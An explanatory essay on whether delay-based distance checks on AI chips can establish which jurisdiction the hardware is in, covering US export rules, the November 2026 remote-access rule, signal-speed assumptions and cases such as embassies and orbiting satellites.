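# Why distance measurements cannot settle which jurisdiction AI hardware is in

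## How distance measurement came into chip export control

Location verification means checking remotely where hardware is. Since 2024, researchers and US lawmakers have taken it up as a way to enforce export controls on AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models. In the method that has drawn the most interest, a server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip answers, and the delay puts a limit on how far away the chip can be.

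### The chips and the controls

An AI chip performs many simple calculations in parallel, which is most of what training or running a model involves. The best-known AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images on a screen. The US company Nvidia now designs GPUs for data centres, such as its H100. Operators mount these chips in servers and connect thousands of them into a cluster. Only a few companies design and fabricate the most advanced chips, so a government with authority over those companies can hope to decide who gets them.

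In October 2022, the United States began restricting exports to China of all advanced chips with certain characteristics. Earlier US controls on computing exports to China had covered chipmaking equipment or particular companies such as Huawei, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), administers the new rules. They also apply to chips made abroad with US inputs and technology, as Kondi explains in *Covert Compute* (2026). According to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), the policy is meant to keep a US lead in the technology and restrict military applications of AI.

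### Why an exporter loses sight of a chip

A controlled chip seldom goes straight from its designer to the company that will use it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the usual channels. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, and others from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro. Many buy from resellers, which get the chips from one of a few large distributors. The resellers are numerous, small and spread across the world.

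Each sale along the way is a chance to divert the goods, says Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). He adds that most AI chips US companies sell abroad come from factories outside the United States, which makes it much harder for US law enforcement to notice a diversion or step in.

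A foreign company that resells a chip remains liable under US export rules. But Nvidia and the server builders are liable for a later diversion only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller intended it. Avellar and Grunewald think following the paperwork through a foreign company may be impractical unless its government cooperates. BIS relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own disclosures and some overseas inspections. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers in 2025 that BIS had no reliable way to know where chips ended up after the first export.

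Nobody knows how many chips are smuggled. Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. An earlier estimate, for 2024 alone, had a central figure of 100,000 and a range from tens of thousands to a million. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly 3% of the world's AI computing power. At the upper end of its range, they would have made up most of China's. All these estimates depend heavily on a guess about how much smuggling goes undetected. The existence of smuggling is no longer in dispute. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive acknowledged it before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026.

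### How a delay-based check works

The fullest early account of a timing check for AI chips is *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Brass and Aarne wrote in 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank. In this check, a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge, typically a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and sends the result back. The landmark verifies the signature and records the round-trip time from challenge to reply, usually a matter of milliseconds.

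Without the signature, any computer near the landmark could reply on behalf of a chip on another continent. This kind of cryptographic proof of identity is called attestation, and it depends on the key staying secret. James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that, according to Nvidia's public documents, the key is on the chip itself, where it is very small and hard to remove. Advocates expect that a firmware update (new low-level software for the chip) would be enough to add the check, because the necessary hardware is already in place.

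Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, roughly two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, so they cover at most 200 kilometres in each millisecond of one-way travel. The travel time therefore sets a distance bound, the greatest distance the chip could be from the landmark.

IAPS works through an example with real network timings. A Japanese company buys a chip and installs it in central Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. A signal takes 4.665 milliseconds each way, so the chip is at most 933 kilometres from Osaka, and IAPS concludes that a location in China is implausible. In a second version, the company resells the chip to a restricted Chinese buyer, who runs it in Shanghai. The one-way time is then 24.24 milliseconds and the bound is 4,848 kilometres. This bound no longer rules out China, though it doesn't prove the chip is there, and IAPS treats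 the result as grounds for a closer look.

Shanghai is only about 1,400 kilometres from Osaka. Internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues, and every delay loosens the bound, so the figure is always a maximum distance. Several landmarks in different directions each give a circle, and the chip must be somewhere in the area where all the circles overlap.

The check also doesn't work on a chip in a crate or a warehouse, because the chip has no power or network connection and cannot answer a challenge. Avellar and Grunewald note that a diversion in transit would go undetected until someone installed the chip and connected it.

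### Why satellite positioning was passed over

GPS is far more precise than timing methods, but its signals can be faked. According to IAPS, GPS can fix a position to within about 3 metres in good conditions, compared with between 10 and 1,000 kilometres for timing methods. However, a GPS receiver calculates its own position from the signals that reach it and then reports the result, and whoever holds the chip can control those signals. Civilian GPS is unencrypted, and one research team built a working device to fake it for about $200. In 2013, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course, and the ship's instruments registered nothing wrong.

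GPS also needs an unobstructed signal from the satellites, but a data centre surrounds its chips with walls, metal and radio interference. Receivers that resist faked signals typically need extra antennas or motion sensors, and an advanced chip has little room for them. Encrypted satellite signals exist, but armed forces reserve them for their own use.

The holder of a chip can feed it false surroundings, so looking up its network address, or the wireless networks and phone masts around it, fails for much the same reason as GPS. In a timing check, the landmark takes the measurement. The holder can delay a reply, which only enlarges the area where the chip might be, but cannot make a signal travel faster than light. CSET's researchers reached a similar ranking by judging five groups of methods on whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only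 physical inspections and timing checks met all four criteria.

Advocates gave up a precise location reading, which a smuggler could easily fake, for a coarse estimate that is harder to fake.

### From internet geolocation to chip policy

The technique of locating a machine by timing its messages is about twenty years older than the proposal to use it on AI chips. An internet address does not contain a location, so in the early 2000s network researchers looked for ways to infer one. IAPS cites a 2004 method by Gueye and colleagues called constraint-based geolocation. Landmarks, which are computers at known locations, first exchange messages with each other to learn how delay relates to distance on their part of the network. Each landmark then times messages to the unknown machine to find the farthest away it could be. That distance is the radius of a circle around the landmark, and the machine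 must lie where the circles overlap. This research mostly did not address deliberate deception.

Cloud computing gave storage companies a reason to cheat. A customer might have a contract, or a legal duty, to keep data in one country, while the company could save money by moving it to another. In 2013 Gondree and Peterson narrowed the problem to testing whether data was where the company had promised, rather than finding data that might be anywhere. Their method assumed that the company had no private network much faster than the public internet, and they acknowledged that a company could break this assumption by leasing dark fibre (spare optical cable) for its own traffic. In 2021 Jiang and colleagues supplied the proof of identity by using a protected area inside the processor at each end of the exchange. IAPS draws on all of this work, but warns that a state-backed smuggler is a much tougher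 opponent than a company trimming its storage costs.

The idea of applying the method to AI chips predates Brass and Aarne's proposal. Aarne, Fist and Withers had discussed location verification in a 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank, and *AI Compute Governance*, an article on the forum LessWrong, builds on a CNAS report to describe a speed-of-light check. Brass and Aarne added a detailed proposal and, most importantly, separated two tasks. They regarded locating any chip anywhere, against a determined opponent, as an unsolved problem. They thought it would soon be feasible to show that a chip is not in a restricted country, with at most a few dozen landmarks and for less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. They conceded that motivated and sophisticated opponents could probably get around the check, and compared it to an email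 spam filter, which is useful although it misses some spam.

Policymakers quickly took an interest in the idea. In early 2025, a report co-written by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt argued for a similar approach. That May, members of both houses of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification on controlled chips. The White House also considered chip tracking, including delay-based checks, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China*. Developers built a rudimentary prototype for the H100. By December 2026, Nvidia had deployed its own anti-smuggling software, Fleet Intelligence, though Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate committee that no company could stop smuggling alone.

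### Distance, place and legal status

A timing check produces a distance in kilometres. An export official deciding whether someone has broken the rules needs to know which country the chip is in, who owns it, who is using it and for what. There are two separate gaps between the distance and those facts.

The first gap is between a distance and a place. Borders do not follow circles, and the circle around Osaka that leaves out China includes Seoul. Delay is also not proportional to distance. IAPS found an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai and 349 between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. The difficulty grows near a border, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) identifies chips close to the border of a controlled country as a case that needs unusually high accuracy. Singapore and Kuala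 Lumpur are only about 300 kilometres apart. This gap is technical, and more landmarks in better positions can narrow it.

More accurate measurement does not close the second gap, which is between a chip's location and the legal facts about it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a GPU in a Singapore server might be running cloud services for a US company or might be part of a training cluster under an intermediary with ties to China. The round-trip time would be the same in both cases, and it would not change if the owner sold the server and left it in its rack. Attestation proves which chip is responding, but the chip's key does not record who last bought the chip or who is renting it.

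Remote use makes this a practical concern. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cites reports of Chinese developers remotely using advanced American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Such use does not require moving the chips across a border. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, whether a licence is needed can depend on where a data centre's customers are headquartered.

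Supporters of the timing check openly say that it reveals little, and they consider this an advantage. Burga told AI Frontiers that it would show nothing about what a customer does with a chip, "not even where exactly the chip is". That is a good answer to privacy concerns, but it also means an export official would still lack this information. Avellar and Grunewald divide verification into location, user and use, and assign the timing check only to location. For user and use, they rely on corporate filings, customers' declarations and audits of cloud providers. This leaves open how much a distance can help establish about a chip's country, owner, user and use, and what other evidence is needed for the rest.

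## What the law asks about a chip

Under US export rules, most of the facts that decide whether a transaction needs a licence can change while a chip stays in its rack. In November 2026, BIS issued a rule that gives more weight to who owns a data centre's customers and what those customers do.

### The questions and the events that raise them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules for dual-use exports. Its 1996 guide *Steps for Using the EAR*, which is part of the regulations, lists five types of facts that determine an exporter's obligations: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do, such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons-proliferation project. Only the second concerns place, and it refers to the country of ultimate destination. A chip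 that leaves the United States for Vietnam and waits in a Singapore warehouse on the way counts as an export to Vietnam.

An exporter first classifies the item and looks up the destination in the Country Chart. An X in the relevant cell means that the exporter needs a licence, unless an exception applies. If there is no X, the exporter still has to check the prohibitions on activities, which apply to every item under the EAR. These forbid dealing with people to whom BIS has denied export privileges, supplying certain end users and end uses, and going ahead with a transaction knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. A chip's history can therefore matter as well as its location, because a company in a permitted country cannot simply buy a chip that it knows arrived there without the necessary licence.

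Three events can trigger a licence requirement for a chip. BIS's *Export* defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States. BIS's *Reexport* defines a reexport as a shipment from one foreign country to another. BIS's *Transfer (in-country)* defines a transfer (in-country) as a change in an item's end use or end user within one foreign country, which can happen without the item moving.

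Whether moving a chip counts as an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer has little to do with how far it travels. Carrying a chip about a kilometre over the causeway from Johor Bahru in Malaysia to Singapore is a reexport, but flying it almost 1,000 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur to Kuching, in Malaysian Borneo, is not. The flight isn't an in-country transfer either if the same company keeps using the chip for the same purpose. A shipment from California to Guam crosses more than 9,000 kilometres of ocean but is not an export, because BIS's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers* exempts shipments among US states and territories.

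The table below sets out the questions that matter most for an AI chip.

| Question | Can the answer change while the chip stays still? | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Which country is the destination? | Rarely | The US government reclassifies a territory, as it did with Hong Kong in 2020 |
| Who is the end user? | Yes | The owner sells the server and leaves it in place |
| Where does the user's ultimate parent have its headquarters? | Yes | A foreign group buys the user |
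| What is the end use? | Yes | A tenant switches from recommending products to training a language model |
| What does the seller or operator know? | Yes | An audit or a news report reveals who is behind a customer |

BIS defines the end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the item, which excludes forwarding agents and other intermediaries. The definition works well for a machine tool, because the same factory usually receives and uses it. It is harder to apply to a rented AI chip, because the data centre company receives the chip but a tenant in another country may use it.

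The ultimate parent is the company at the top of an ownership chain. A firm with its office, staff and registration in Kuala Lumpur can have an ultimate parent in Shenzhen. The evidence for this is in company registers and shareholder agreements, sometimes in several countries.

Knowledge is the least physical of these facts. Under the EAR, it includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and BIS can infer that awareness from a person's wilful avoidance of the facts. If two exporters shipped identical servers to the same prohibited customer in the same building, one who had no reason to suspect anything might not have broken a rule that depends on knowledge. BIS tells exporters to look for "red flags", abnormal circumstances suggesting that the use, user or destination may be inappropriate. An exporter who learns from a timing check that a chip's round-trip time has jumped,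 and sells more chips to the same customer without asking why, would find it harder to plead ignorance.

### The November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, renting out computing power was mostly outside these rules. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that the EAR did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014. As a result, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a licence to take delivery of advanced AI chips but could rent the same chips from a nearby data centre without one.

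The new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, is meant to stop companies from getting around the controls in this way. (It refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", following an executive order.) The rule makes a certain kind of renting a controlled end use of the chip, but it does not declare that renting out a chip is an export. Wiley Rein reads it as narrowing the 2009 position without entirely overturning it.

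The new section of the regulations, § 744.24, requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips in-country if the party making the transaction has knowledge that a data centre will use them to provide a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. The requirement covers indirect as well as direct access, so it still applies if a reseller stands between the data centre and the Chinese customer. BIS reviews licence applications case by case.

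Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the threshold for "significant" as 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the unit that US chip controls use for computing capacity, and the formula for a single chip is:

TPP = 2 × M × b

Here M is the chip's peak rate in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it multiplies. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is the basic step in running a neural network. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately, as chip makers do in their advertising. Counted this way, an H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,800. With 8-bit numbers the rate doubles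 and the length halves, so the TPP is the same. The threshold therefore corresponds to about 760 H100s.

TPP describes what chips could do at full speed, so a tenant with access to 1,000 H100s is above the threshold even if half of them are idle.

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities with network connections that let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator cannot stay below the limit by dividing one customer's chips between two such buildings. The firm advises operators of several sites to consider whether BIS would count them together, and suggests that companies may want to raise the method of aggregation in the comment period, which runs until 19 January 2027. The legal position of a chip in a linked facility can depend on a network contract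 and on chips elsewhere.

The rule also covers changes after the original export. If a data centre later starts to supply computing power above the threshold to a company in the restricted group, the owner, operator or whoever else makes the transfer needs a licence, even if they had no role in the original sale. The rule still applies if the chips are installed in a foreign-made server.

Data centres that had such customers before the rule came out must obtain a licence within 90 days of its effective date, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Their legal position changed even though their chips and customers did not. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legal status of such earlier arrangements significant but contestable.

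An exception covers commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception depends entirely on purpose, since the same model of chip can rank videos or train a language model.

A separate part of the rule applies by location. It adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unacceptable, and for transfers within those countries. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. The requirement also depends partly on ownership, because it doesn't apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. Two neighbouring data centres in Malaysia could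 therefore order the same servers, and only the one without a US parent would need a licence.

The exclusion for US companies covers only this country-based requirement. Section 744.24 applies to overseas data centres whoever owns them, so a US company that rents chips in Malaysia to a large Chinese tenant still needs a licence. But a chip that never leaves the United States undergoes no export, reexport or in-country transfer, so a Chinese company that rents it there seems to fall outside § 744.24. A national border therefore still makes a considerable difference.

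BIS relies on companies to find out most of these facts. Data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must investigate their customers thoroughly and check whether anyone in the restricted countries owns or controls them, even indirectly. In a January 2026 rule, BIS had already required certain licence applicants to list remote users who are in China or seven other places, or whose ultimate parent is. Those applicants also had to show that the recipient would screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

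### A data centre in Johor changes tenants

Suppose a Malaysian company runs a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, with 1,000 H100s that it acquired lawfully before the new rule. A Malaysian software firm rents all of them. A landmark in Singapore sends the chips a challenge and receives valid replies after 1 millisecond. The signal spent at most half a millisecond travelling each way, so the chips are within 100 kilometres of the landmark. A circle of that radius includes Singapore, southern Johor and some Indonesian islands, and excludes China.

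The software firm then leaves and a company headquartered in Shenzhen takes over the lease, but the round-trip time is still 1 millisecond. The 1,000 chips have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million, which is above the threshold. The operator knows who its new tenant is, so it needs a licence under § 744.24.

Suppose instead that the software firm stays and a Chinese group buys it. The lease, the staff and the programs running on the chips may all remain the same, but the tenant now has an ultimate parent in China. A lawyer could argue that no in-country transfer has taken place, since the same firm is doing the same work. BIS's account of the rule suggests otherwise, because it covers a data centre that "starts providing" computing power to companies with such a parent, and this one does so on the day of the purchase. The operator's liability might also depend on when it learned of the purchase,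 or whether it had avoided finding out.

The amount of computing matters too. If the Shenzhen company rents only 700 of the chips, their combined TPP is about 11.1 million and § 744.24 does not require a licence. If it also rents 100 H100s in a Thai data centre that the operator has linked to the one in Johor, the total rises to about 12.7 million, and the Johor chips become part of a controlled end use because of hardware in another country. If the company uses all of them for a commercial recommender system, the exception applies until it starts training a language model on them.

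Selling the hardware can have a similar effect. If the data centre had belonged to a US company, it could have received new chips under the exclusion for US firms. If that company then sold the servers to a Malaysian buyer, the sale would be a transfer within Malaysia to a company outside the exclusion, and would need a licence even if the servers stayed where they were.

In some of these cases the data centre's network traffic or power use might change, but the timing check measures neither. The check would still be of some use to BIS, because it would show that the operator had not shipped the responding chips to Shenzhen. An investigator could then concentrate on leases and company registers.

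### When a location does not settle jurisdiction

The Johor chips also raise a problem with the phrase "which jurisdiction", because a chip can be under more than one. The EAR apply to all items of US origin "wherever located", in BIS's words, and to many foreign-made ones. A US-origin chip in Johor is therefore under US jurisdiction as well as Malaysian. The United States can make rules about the chip and punish companies that break them, but its agents cannot search the building without Malaysia's consent. A perfect location reading would help to identify the government that controls access to the building, but would not show that only that government's law applied.

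Governments also decide what counts as a country under their rules. The EAR listed Hong Kong separately from China until December 2020, when BIS removed the separate listing after a presidential order found that Hong Kong was no longer autonomous enough to justify different treatment. From then on, a server in Kowloon was in China under US export controls, although neither the server nor the border had moved. Macau has the same constitutional status within China as Hong Kong and is only about 60 kilometres away, but the November 2026 rule names it separately. A landmark operator who wanted to exclude "China" would have to take the list of territories from the regulations, because an ordinary map would not show it.

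Disputed territory is harder to assign to a jurisdiction. BIS's definitions refer separately to the Crimea region of Ukraine and the "so-called" Donetsk and Luhansk People's Republics, wording that treats all three as parts of Ukraine but distinguishes them from the rest of the country. Russia claims all three and controls Crimea. Even if a landmark could place a server in the Crimean city of Simferopol to the nearest metre, an official would still need to know whose view of the territory applied, and for what purpose.

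An embassy stands on the host country's territory, although many people believe it is foreign soil. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations (1961) refers to a foreign state acquiring premises on the host's territory (Article 21) and requires diplomats to respect the host's laws (Article 41). Article 22 makes the premises "inviolable", so the host's officials may enter only with the consent of the head of the mission. US export law is consistent with this. A server sent to the US embassy in Kuala Lumpur has left the United States, and BIS's exemption for shipments among US states, territories and possessions does not mention embassies. A timing check that placed the server in Malaysia would be right, but Malaysian inspectors could not enter the embassy to examine it without permission.

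Estonia has extended this kind of protection to a server room. It keeps copies of important state databases in a government data centre in Luxembourg, so that the state can keep functioning if an attack disables its systems at home. People call this a data embassy, although it is not a diplomatic mission in the usual sense, and the two countries signed a separate agreement for it in 2017. The premises remain Luxembourg's territory, but the agreement makes them inviolable and exempt from search, and Luxembourg's officials need Estonia's approval to enter. A measurement that placed the servers in Luxembourg would be correct, but it would be a mistake to conclude that a Luxembourg court could have the police seize them.

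The same legal arrangement could cover AI chips. Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, published in 2025, would allow foreign governments and companies to run data centres in the kingdom under varying degrees of foreign law. For an American exporter, the destination of a chip in such a data centre would presumably still be Saudi Arabia, but the end user could be another state.

No state has territory in orbit, because the Outer Space Treaty (1967) rules out claims of sovereignty over outer space. The treaty instead ties jurisdiction to a register. Under Article VIII, the state that has a space object on its registry "shall retain jurisdiction and control over such object". The Registration Convention (1975) allows only a launching state to register the object. A launching state is one that launches the object, procures the launch, or has territory or a facility that the launch uses. If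 several states qualify, they agree on which of them will register it. A later sale does not by itself move the satellite to the buyer's registry.

In November 2025 the US company Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an H100, as a step towards data centres in orbit. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about an hour and a half and passes over many countries each day. Timing signals could help to show which country it was above at a given moment, but jurisdiction over the satellite does not depend on that.

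US export rules can treat a change in a spacecraft's ownership as an export, much as they treat shipping goods abroad. BIS does not count launching an item into space as an export. But under its definition, a person in the United States who transfers the registration, control or ownership of a spacecraft to someone in China exports it, even if it stays in the same orbit. A sale to a German company would usually not be an export under this provision, which for most spacecraft covers only buyers in, or nationals of, Country Group D:5.

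The law is less clear about renting out chips in orbit. Suppose a US company launches a computing satellite from Florida and rents its chips to a Chinese company. The launch is not an export, and the chips are not in any foreign country, so a reexport or an in-country transfer seems impossible. Unless the lease gives the tenant "control" of the spacecraft, it is hard to see which event would trigger § 744.24. The same lease in Johor could require a licence.

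## Theory: what a maximum distance can and cannot establish

A timing check shows an export official that a device answered a fresh challenge with the right signature, and that the answer arrived within the recorded round-trip time. With a few assumptions, the official can derive a maximum distance from these facts. The derivation also shows which legal questions a better measurement could answer and which no measurement of this kind could.

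### The formula and its assumptions

Suppose a chip is at distance d from the landmark and no signal between them travels faster than v. The challenge takes at least d/v to arrive. The chip then works out its reply, which takes at least some shortest possible processing time t, and the reply needs at least another d/v to get back. Detours and queues can add to the total but cannot subtract from it, so

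RTT ≥ 2d/v + t

and therefore

d ≤ v(RTT − t)/2

Cryptographers call this type of check a distance-bounding protocol, after Brands and Chaum's *Distance-Bounding Protocols* (1994). Brands and Chaum were concerned with fraud at cash machines, where a customer's smart card should be able to check that the genuine machine is close by. *Realization of RF Distance Bounding*, by Rasmussen and Čapkun, gives the same formula for radio devices.

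The formula holds only if the reply depends on the challenge and nobody can guess the challenge in advance. Otherwise, a device could send its answer early. The landmark's clock must also be accurate, and the landmark must be where its operator thinks it is. v must be at least the speed of the fastest link the chip's holder could use, and t must be no longer than the shortest possible processing time.

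The recorded positions of landmarks are sometimes wrong. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested whether a customer who rents a GPU can check where it is. They used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices with published coordinates. One of the 169 devices that got a reply apparently received it from a great distance in under a millisecond, which is physically impossible. Alpay and Alpay attributed this to a wrong registered position and discarded the reading. Such an error moves the whole circle, and a less extreme one would be harder to notice.

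### Choosing the speed

Each millisecond of round-trip time adds 100 kilometres to the radius at the usual figure for optical fibre, 200 kilometres per millisecond. It adds about 150 kilometres at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond.

A bound meant to hold whatever equipment the chip's holder has must use the speed of light in a vacuum, even though most internet traffic travels through ordinary fibre, where light is slower. Radio signals in air travel at almost the vacuum speed, and so does light in hollow-core fibre, a newer type of cable that guides light through air or gas instead of solid glass. In *Relativistic Position Verification with Coherent States* (Fan-Yuan, Shan and colleagues, 2026), signals crossing about 980 metres of hollow-core fibre took only about 22 nanoseconds longer than light would in a vacuum. Ordinary fibre would have added about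 1,600 nanoseconds.

The choice of signal speed can change whether a measurement rules out China. In IAPS's Osaka example, the chip is in Tokyo, and the fibre speed places it within 933 kilometres of Osaka. The nearest part of China, a strip of land by the North Korean and Russian borders, is about 960 kilometres from Osaka, so it falls outside the circle by less than 30 kilometres. At vacuum speed the radius is 1,399 kilometres, and the circle includes much of north-eastern China and just reaches Shanghai.

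A smuggler in Shanghai is unlikely to have a nearly straight link to Osaka that carries signals at nearly the speed of light. An official may therefore reasonably accept the fibre figure, but the conclusion then depends on a judgement about the smuggler's equipment as well as on physics. IAPS takes roughly this position, using the fibre figure and suggesting a change to the vacuum figure if faster links become a serious concern. The fibre circle around Osaka also includes part of North Korea. IAPS sets this aside because the country is so poorly connected to the internet, which is a sensible inference but not one drawn from the timing.

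The vacuum figure makes it harder for honest owners to show that their chips are nearby. If a chip is connected by straight ordinary fibre and replies instantly, its round trip takes d/100 milliseconds. The landmark multiplies this by 150 and gets a radius of 1.5d, which is 50% more than the true distance. Real routes are longer. IAPS describes a packet from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 kilometres, although the cities are about 7,500 kilometres apart. A reply along such a route would give a radius of at least 2.2 times the true distance. In informal trials with real network timings, IAPS found that the vacuum rule might often fail to confirm that chips were close enough, perhaps in more than half of cases.

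### Allowing for processing time

Subtracting t makes the radius smaller, so a landmark operator has a reason to allow generously for the time a chip needs to sign its reply. Rasmussen and Čapkun explain that this is unsafe because a device that processes faster than the operator assumed will appear closer than it is. Suppose an operator allows 1 millisecond for signing and the holder finds a way to sign in 0.2 milliseconds. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the bound is then 120 kilometres too small.

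The safe choice is to set t to zero unless someone has proved a minimum response time for any device that could hold the key. Measuring how long chips normally take does not prove a minimum, because the holder may be able to change the conditions. With t at zero, processing time is counted as travel time, so a chip that takes 1 millisecond to sign adds 150 kilometres to the radius.

IAPS based the Osaka example on ordinary pings between data centres, which involve no signature. If signing added 0.3 milliseconds, the radius would grow by 30 kilometres even at fibre speed, and the circle would touch China.

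### Why a slow reply proves nothing

A quick reply shows that the device is near, but a slow reply is compatible with any distance from zero up to the maximum that the delay allows. A chip in the next room can take 50 milliseconds to answer because the network is congested or because its owner has added a delay. Alpay and Alpay call round-trip time "one-sided evidence" because a long delay does not show whether a machine is inside or outside a forbidden region.

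Delay can only loosen the bound, so it helps to repeat the measurement. A later design memo from IAPS suggests that each landmark send about 20 pings and keep the shortest round trip. Every reading gives a true upper limit on the distance, so the lowest is also true, provided that the chip has not moved between pings. The average of the readings would also be a true limit, but usually a looser one.

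The same memo proposes another way to convert delay into distance. Landmarks would time messages among themselves, then fit a curve of maximum distance against delay, with about 95% of observations below it. The resulting circles are smaller and more useful than those based on the speed of light. However, roughly one observation in twenty would lie beyond the supposed maximum even if nobody cheated. Also, the curve describes the links that landmarks use, which may be slower than the ones a smuggler can get.

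*VerLoc* (Kohls and Diaz, 2021) describes a system that locates servers in a decentralised network by estimating each one's most likely coordinates and the probability that it is in a given country. Its median error in live use was 60 kilometres. Such an estimate may be good enough to decide which data centre to inspect, but it does not rule out unlikely locations.

### The feasible region

The feasible region is the area where the discs around all the landmarks overlap, provided the same device answered every landmark. Adding a landmark can only shrink that region or leave it unchanged.

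The readings settle a question only if every place in the feasible region gives the same answer. They exclude China only if no part of the region is in China. They confirm that a chip is in Malaysia only if the whole region is in Malaysia, apart from any sea where nobody could be running a data centre. Confirming one country means excluding all the others, so it usually takes much better measurements than excluding a single distant country.

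Suppose two landmarks are 100 kilometres apart and a chip sits halfway between them, connected to each by straight ordinary fibre. Each true distance is 50 kilometres and each vacuum radius is 75. Each disc covers about 17,700 square kilometres, and their lens-shaped overlap covers about 3,900. The overlap still extends 25 kilometres from the chip towards each landmark and 56 kilometres to either side. If the operator added landmarks all the way round, each 50 kilometres from the chip, the region would shrink at best to a disc with a radius of 25 kilometres, which a border 10 kilometres from the chip would still cross.

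A site near a border therefore needs some closer landmarks, not just more landmarks at the same distance. If the border is b kilometres from the chip and the landmark is directly on the opposite side of the chip from the border, the landmark must be less than 2b kilometres from the chip, even with perfect ordinary fibre. IAPS recommends especially dense coverage near the borders between Taiwan and China and between South and North Korea.

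Alpay and Alpay's experiments show how much depends on the position of the landmarks. They first timed messages between 30 fixed landmarks and a rented GPU, which its provider said was in Sofia. The smallest disc had a radius of 3,168 kilometres. The readings excluded nine of eleven test locations, including New York and Mumbai, but left both Sofia and Reykjavik possible, though they are about 3,700 kilometres apart. They ruled out Reykjavik using other evidence, such as the machine's Bulgarian internet provider. In a separate run on an Nvidia B200 GPU, the nearest RIPE Atlas device got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which gives a radius of 79 kilometres at fibre speed and 118 at vacuum speed. That run excluded all the false locations.

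### A reply to Kuala Lumpur and a reply to Singapore

In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of IAPS explains the timing check using Malaysia as an example. If a chip is supposed to be in Malaysia, he says, officials "can rule out that the chip is further away". A landmark in central Kuala Lumpur illustrates how much this check can establish.

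Suppose the chip replies after 5 milliseconds. It is then at most 500 kilometres away at fibre speed, or 750 at vacuum speed. The nearest point of mainland China, at the southern tip of Yunnan province, is about 2,000 kilometres away, and the island of Hainan is about 1,870. Even Fiery Cross Reef, a disputed reef in the South China Sea where China has built an airfield, is about 1,430 kilometres away. The reply therefore rules out all three places by a wide margin. Any reply within 12 milliseconds would still rule out Hainan and the mainland.

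The same reply does not exclude Singapore or the Thai border town of Betong, each about 300 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, or Dumai, a port on the Indonesian island of Sumatra, which is only about 165 kilometres away. The vacuum circle also reaches the southern tip of Vietnam, about 690 kilometres away, but the fibre circle does not. Kuching, in Malaysian Borneo, is outside both circles, so the reply excludes part of Malaysia while leaving several foreign countries possible.

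A 5-millisecond reply is enough for an official who only wants to know whether the chip is in mainland China. But it cannot show whether the chip has been sent from Malaysia to Singapore or Thailand, which would be a reexport under US rules. The nearest Indonesian land is roughly 110 kilometres from central Kuala Lumpur, so a reply within about 0.7 milliseconds would leave only Malaysia and the sea as possible locations. A chip in the same city as the landmark might reply that quickly.

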